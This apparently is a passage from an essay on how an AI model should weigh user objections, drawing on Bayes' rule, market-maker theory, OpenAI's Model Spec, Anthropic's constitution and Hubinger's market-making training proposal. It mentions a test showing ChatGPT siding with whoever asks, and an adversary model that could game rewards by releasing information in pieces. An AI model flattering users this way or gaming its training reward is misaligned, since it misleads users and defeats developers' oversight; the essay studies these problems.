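An assistant in the top row would keep telling the user that the old head was still in office. It would have applied the right likelihood ratio but failed to allow for an objection it could have foreseen. Its lack of any record of a March resignation is not evidence that she stayed, because it would have no record either way. The best response is to search, if the assistant can. If search is unavailable, it can say when its information ends and continue on the assumption that she has left.

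The rules are hard to apply to contested moral questions. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, the assistant gives a view, and the user says the view is mistaken. To measure a likelihood ratio, a developer would need to know which answers are wrong, and can't look that up in an archive. Philosophers also disagree about whether such questions have right answers, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the assistant's view to have an 80% probability of being right.

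The rules still apply to parts of the dispute. Evidence about whether fish feel pain can be strong or weak like any other evidence. A new argument deserves consideration, unlike the fifth repetition of an old one. A developer can also test for consistency without knowing the truth. As TWiT describes, Sargent told ChatGPT about a made-up quarrel from each side in turn, to see whether it would favour whoever was asking. If an assistant tells both people that they were right and the other was wrong, at least one of its verdicts is mistaken.

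OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for caution. OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. The passage is about obeying instructions, but the worry partly applies to answering moral questions too, since one company's moral opinions would reach a very large number of people. But giving way to each user is no more neutral, because each one just hears that they were right.

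### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. An edition from before GPT-4.5 already covered excessive agreement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, OpenAI wanted its models to be more like "a firm sounding board" than "a sponge that doles out praise".

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against two opposite errors. It says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, while one that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism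 or worse".

These resemble sycophancy and stubbornness, but the passage is about what people want, not what is true. The user has better evidence than the model about what the user wants, so the warning against substituting the model's judgment is easy to justify. The same deference about the year a station opened would be a mistake. An assistant that read the passage as a general instruction to follow the user would fail the Canberra test.

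Other parts of the document match the rules more closely. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and that a new subsection treats conversations and memories as evidence of people's intentions and preferences. According to Mowshowitz, a model should also check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection, which is close to asking a question when the reply could change the decision.

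OpenAI's clearest guidance on unverified claims is a rule about actions that users and developers can't override. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if someone describes the task as a simulation or a test. Suppose a user says that a customer database is only a copy and safe to delete. The assistant can believe the user, who may well be telling the truth, and still pause to check, because deleting a real database could do far more harm than the pause. Requiring stronger evidence for riskier actions leads to the same behaviour, but unlike OpenAI's rule, that requirement would relax as the possible harm got smaller.

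The Model Spec also covers who gets to decide, which the eight rules leave out. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as warning people who are making a mistake but letting them make it. Suppose a user wants 1871 engraved on a plaque for their own garden, and the assistant still gives 1874 a 70% chance. The assistant can say so once and then lay out the text with 1871. Its belief hasn't changed, and it has misled nobody. The property seller's case is different because buyers would read the false date and had no part in the decision.

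Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A training set about pushback would have the same problem if it consisted of Canberra and flat-earth questions, because a model could pass it by never changing its answer. The trade-off between resisting errors and accepting corrections suggests that such a model might also reject a nurse's correction. Written guidance is also weak evidence of how models actually behave. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes.

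The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 instead mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the gap has widened. The eight rules are closer in form to OpenAI's document, but explaining the reasons helps here because every rule in the table has a condition. A model that had learned why repetition usually adds nothing would also treat a user who has just walked to the platform to read the plaque as an exception. Under either approach, someone still has to measure how often users are right about railway history.

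### Training a model to anticipate arguments

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses market making for a different purpose. It proposes a way to train a model to predict what a person would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments.

The simplest version involves a yes-or-no question, a person and two models. One model, the market maker, predicts the probability that the person will finally assign to "yes". The other, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker sees the argument and predicts again. The models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. Training rewards the market maker for matching the person's final belief, and the adversary for how far it moves the prediction. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the market maker to answer questions.

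Hubinger's analogy is a prediction market whose traders can influence the outcome. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the person ends up believing the answer is 1874 costs 80 cents, and the opposite share costs 20 cents. A trader who knows an argument that would lower the person's belief to 50% can buy the opposite share for 20 cents and make it worth 50. A trader whose argument would raise the belief to 90% can buy the 1874 share for 80 cents and make it worth 90. Traders profit by moving the belief away from the price, so if the price stays steady while they are free to use any argument, it should already reflect what the person would think after hearing every argument.

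That is close to giving an answer whose confidence allows for foreseeable objections, and a model trained this way might do it well. But the adversary is trained to move the prediction whatever the truth is, so only its argument carries information, not the fact that it objected. A user's decision to object is itself evidence, and the Glosten–Milgrom model measures how strong that evidence is. Hubinger's scheme has no informed or noise traders, so there is no mix of them to estimate.

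Another difference is that the asset in the station example pays out if 1874 is true, while Hubinger's pays out if a person comes to believe it. If a forged poster would convince nearly everyone that the station opened in 1871, Hubinger's market maker, if perfectly trained, would predict 1871. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may convince people more than true ones, and hopes to reduce the problem by letting the adversary question and inspect earlier copies of itself to expose lies. A commenter on the post made the same point about the whole approach, that a belief can be wrong even if nobody can change it any further.

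The adversary must also optimize only for the reward from its current argument. If it also optimized for future rewards, Hubinger explains, it could get more in total by releasing its information in tiny pieces. This resembles the persistent user whose objections should count once, but here the developer has to prevent the behaviour in training rather than discount it afterwards.

Commenters on the post also argued that the method is weaker than debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges. Market making requires the person to reach the right conclusion themselves, while a debate judge only has to tell which argument is better. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market maker's own predictions on simpler questions. A commenter answered that such citations can be circular. The adversary might support "8 − 5 = 2" with the prediction that 2 + 5 is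 8, and support that with the prediction that 8 − 5 is 2. An assistant that defends the 1874 date by quoting its own earlier message is also reasoning in a circle.

More recently, *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes market making among several language-model agents as an alternative to debate. The aim is again to make honest beliefs the stable result of the agents' incentives, not to interpret what a user meant by "that's wrong".

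### Whether markets add anything to Bayes' rule

A reader could accept all eight rules without the comparison to market makers. In the thousand station conversations, an objection works like a medical test that catches 20% of wrong answers and gives a false alarm for 5% of right ones. A doctor would get the same 50% without knowing what a bid-ask spread is. Each formula for what a dealer learns from an order is Bayes' rule with assumptions about who trades. The market-making analogy can also mislead, for example by making hedged wording look like a wide spread.

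This is a correct objection to using markets as a justification. An assistant would have no reason to adopt a rule that followed from the dealer's situation but not from Bayes' rule and the facts about users. The dealer's protective low bid is one such rule.

Bayes' rule requires the probability that a user objects when the answer is wrong and the probability that a user objects when it is right, but it doesn't supply either one. For a medical test, a laboratory can measure the equivalent probabilities, and they stay the same whatever the doctor does with the result. But users react to how an assistant treats them, so both probabilities can change when the assistant gives way more or less readily. A market-making model likewise has to solve jointly for what orders mean and how traders respond to the dealer's prices.

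Market models also start from the fact that people choose whether to trade, whereas a medical test is run because a doctor orders it. General discussions of disagreement can easily miss this difference, but in the station example an unprompted objection lowered the assistant's confidence by 25 points more than a "no" it had asked for. Researchers' trouble with PIN is also a warning to developers who hope to infer what users know by counting objections.

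One weakness of this reply is that some of the most useful results about users who react come from outside market theory, including Crawford and Sobel's model of advice and Frankel and Kartik's model of data that people can game. Someone could derive most of the eight rules from those models and Bayes' rule without reading about dealers. The dealer's problem is an especially close match only when a user says "that's wrong" and nothing else, so the assistant has only the direction of the disagreement to learn from. Once the user adds a date, a document or an error message, the assistant has something to check, and the market model is less useful.
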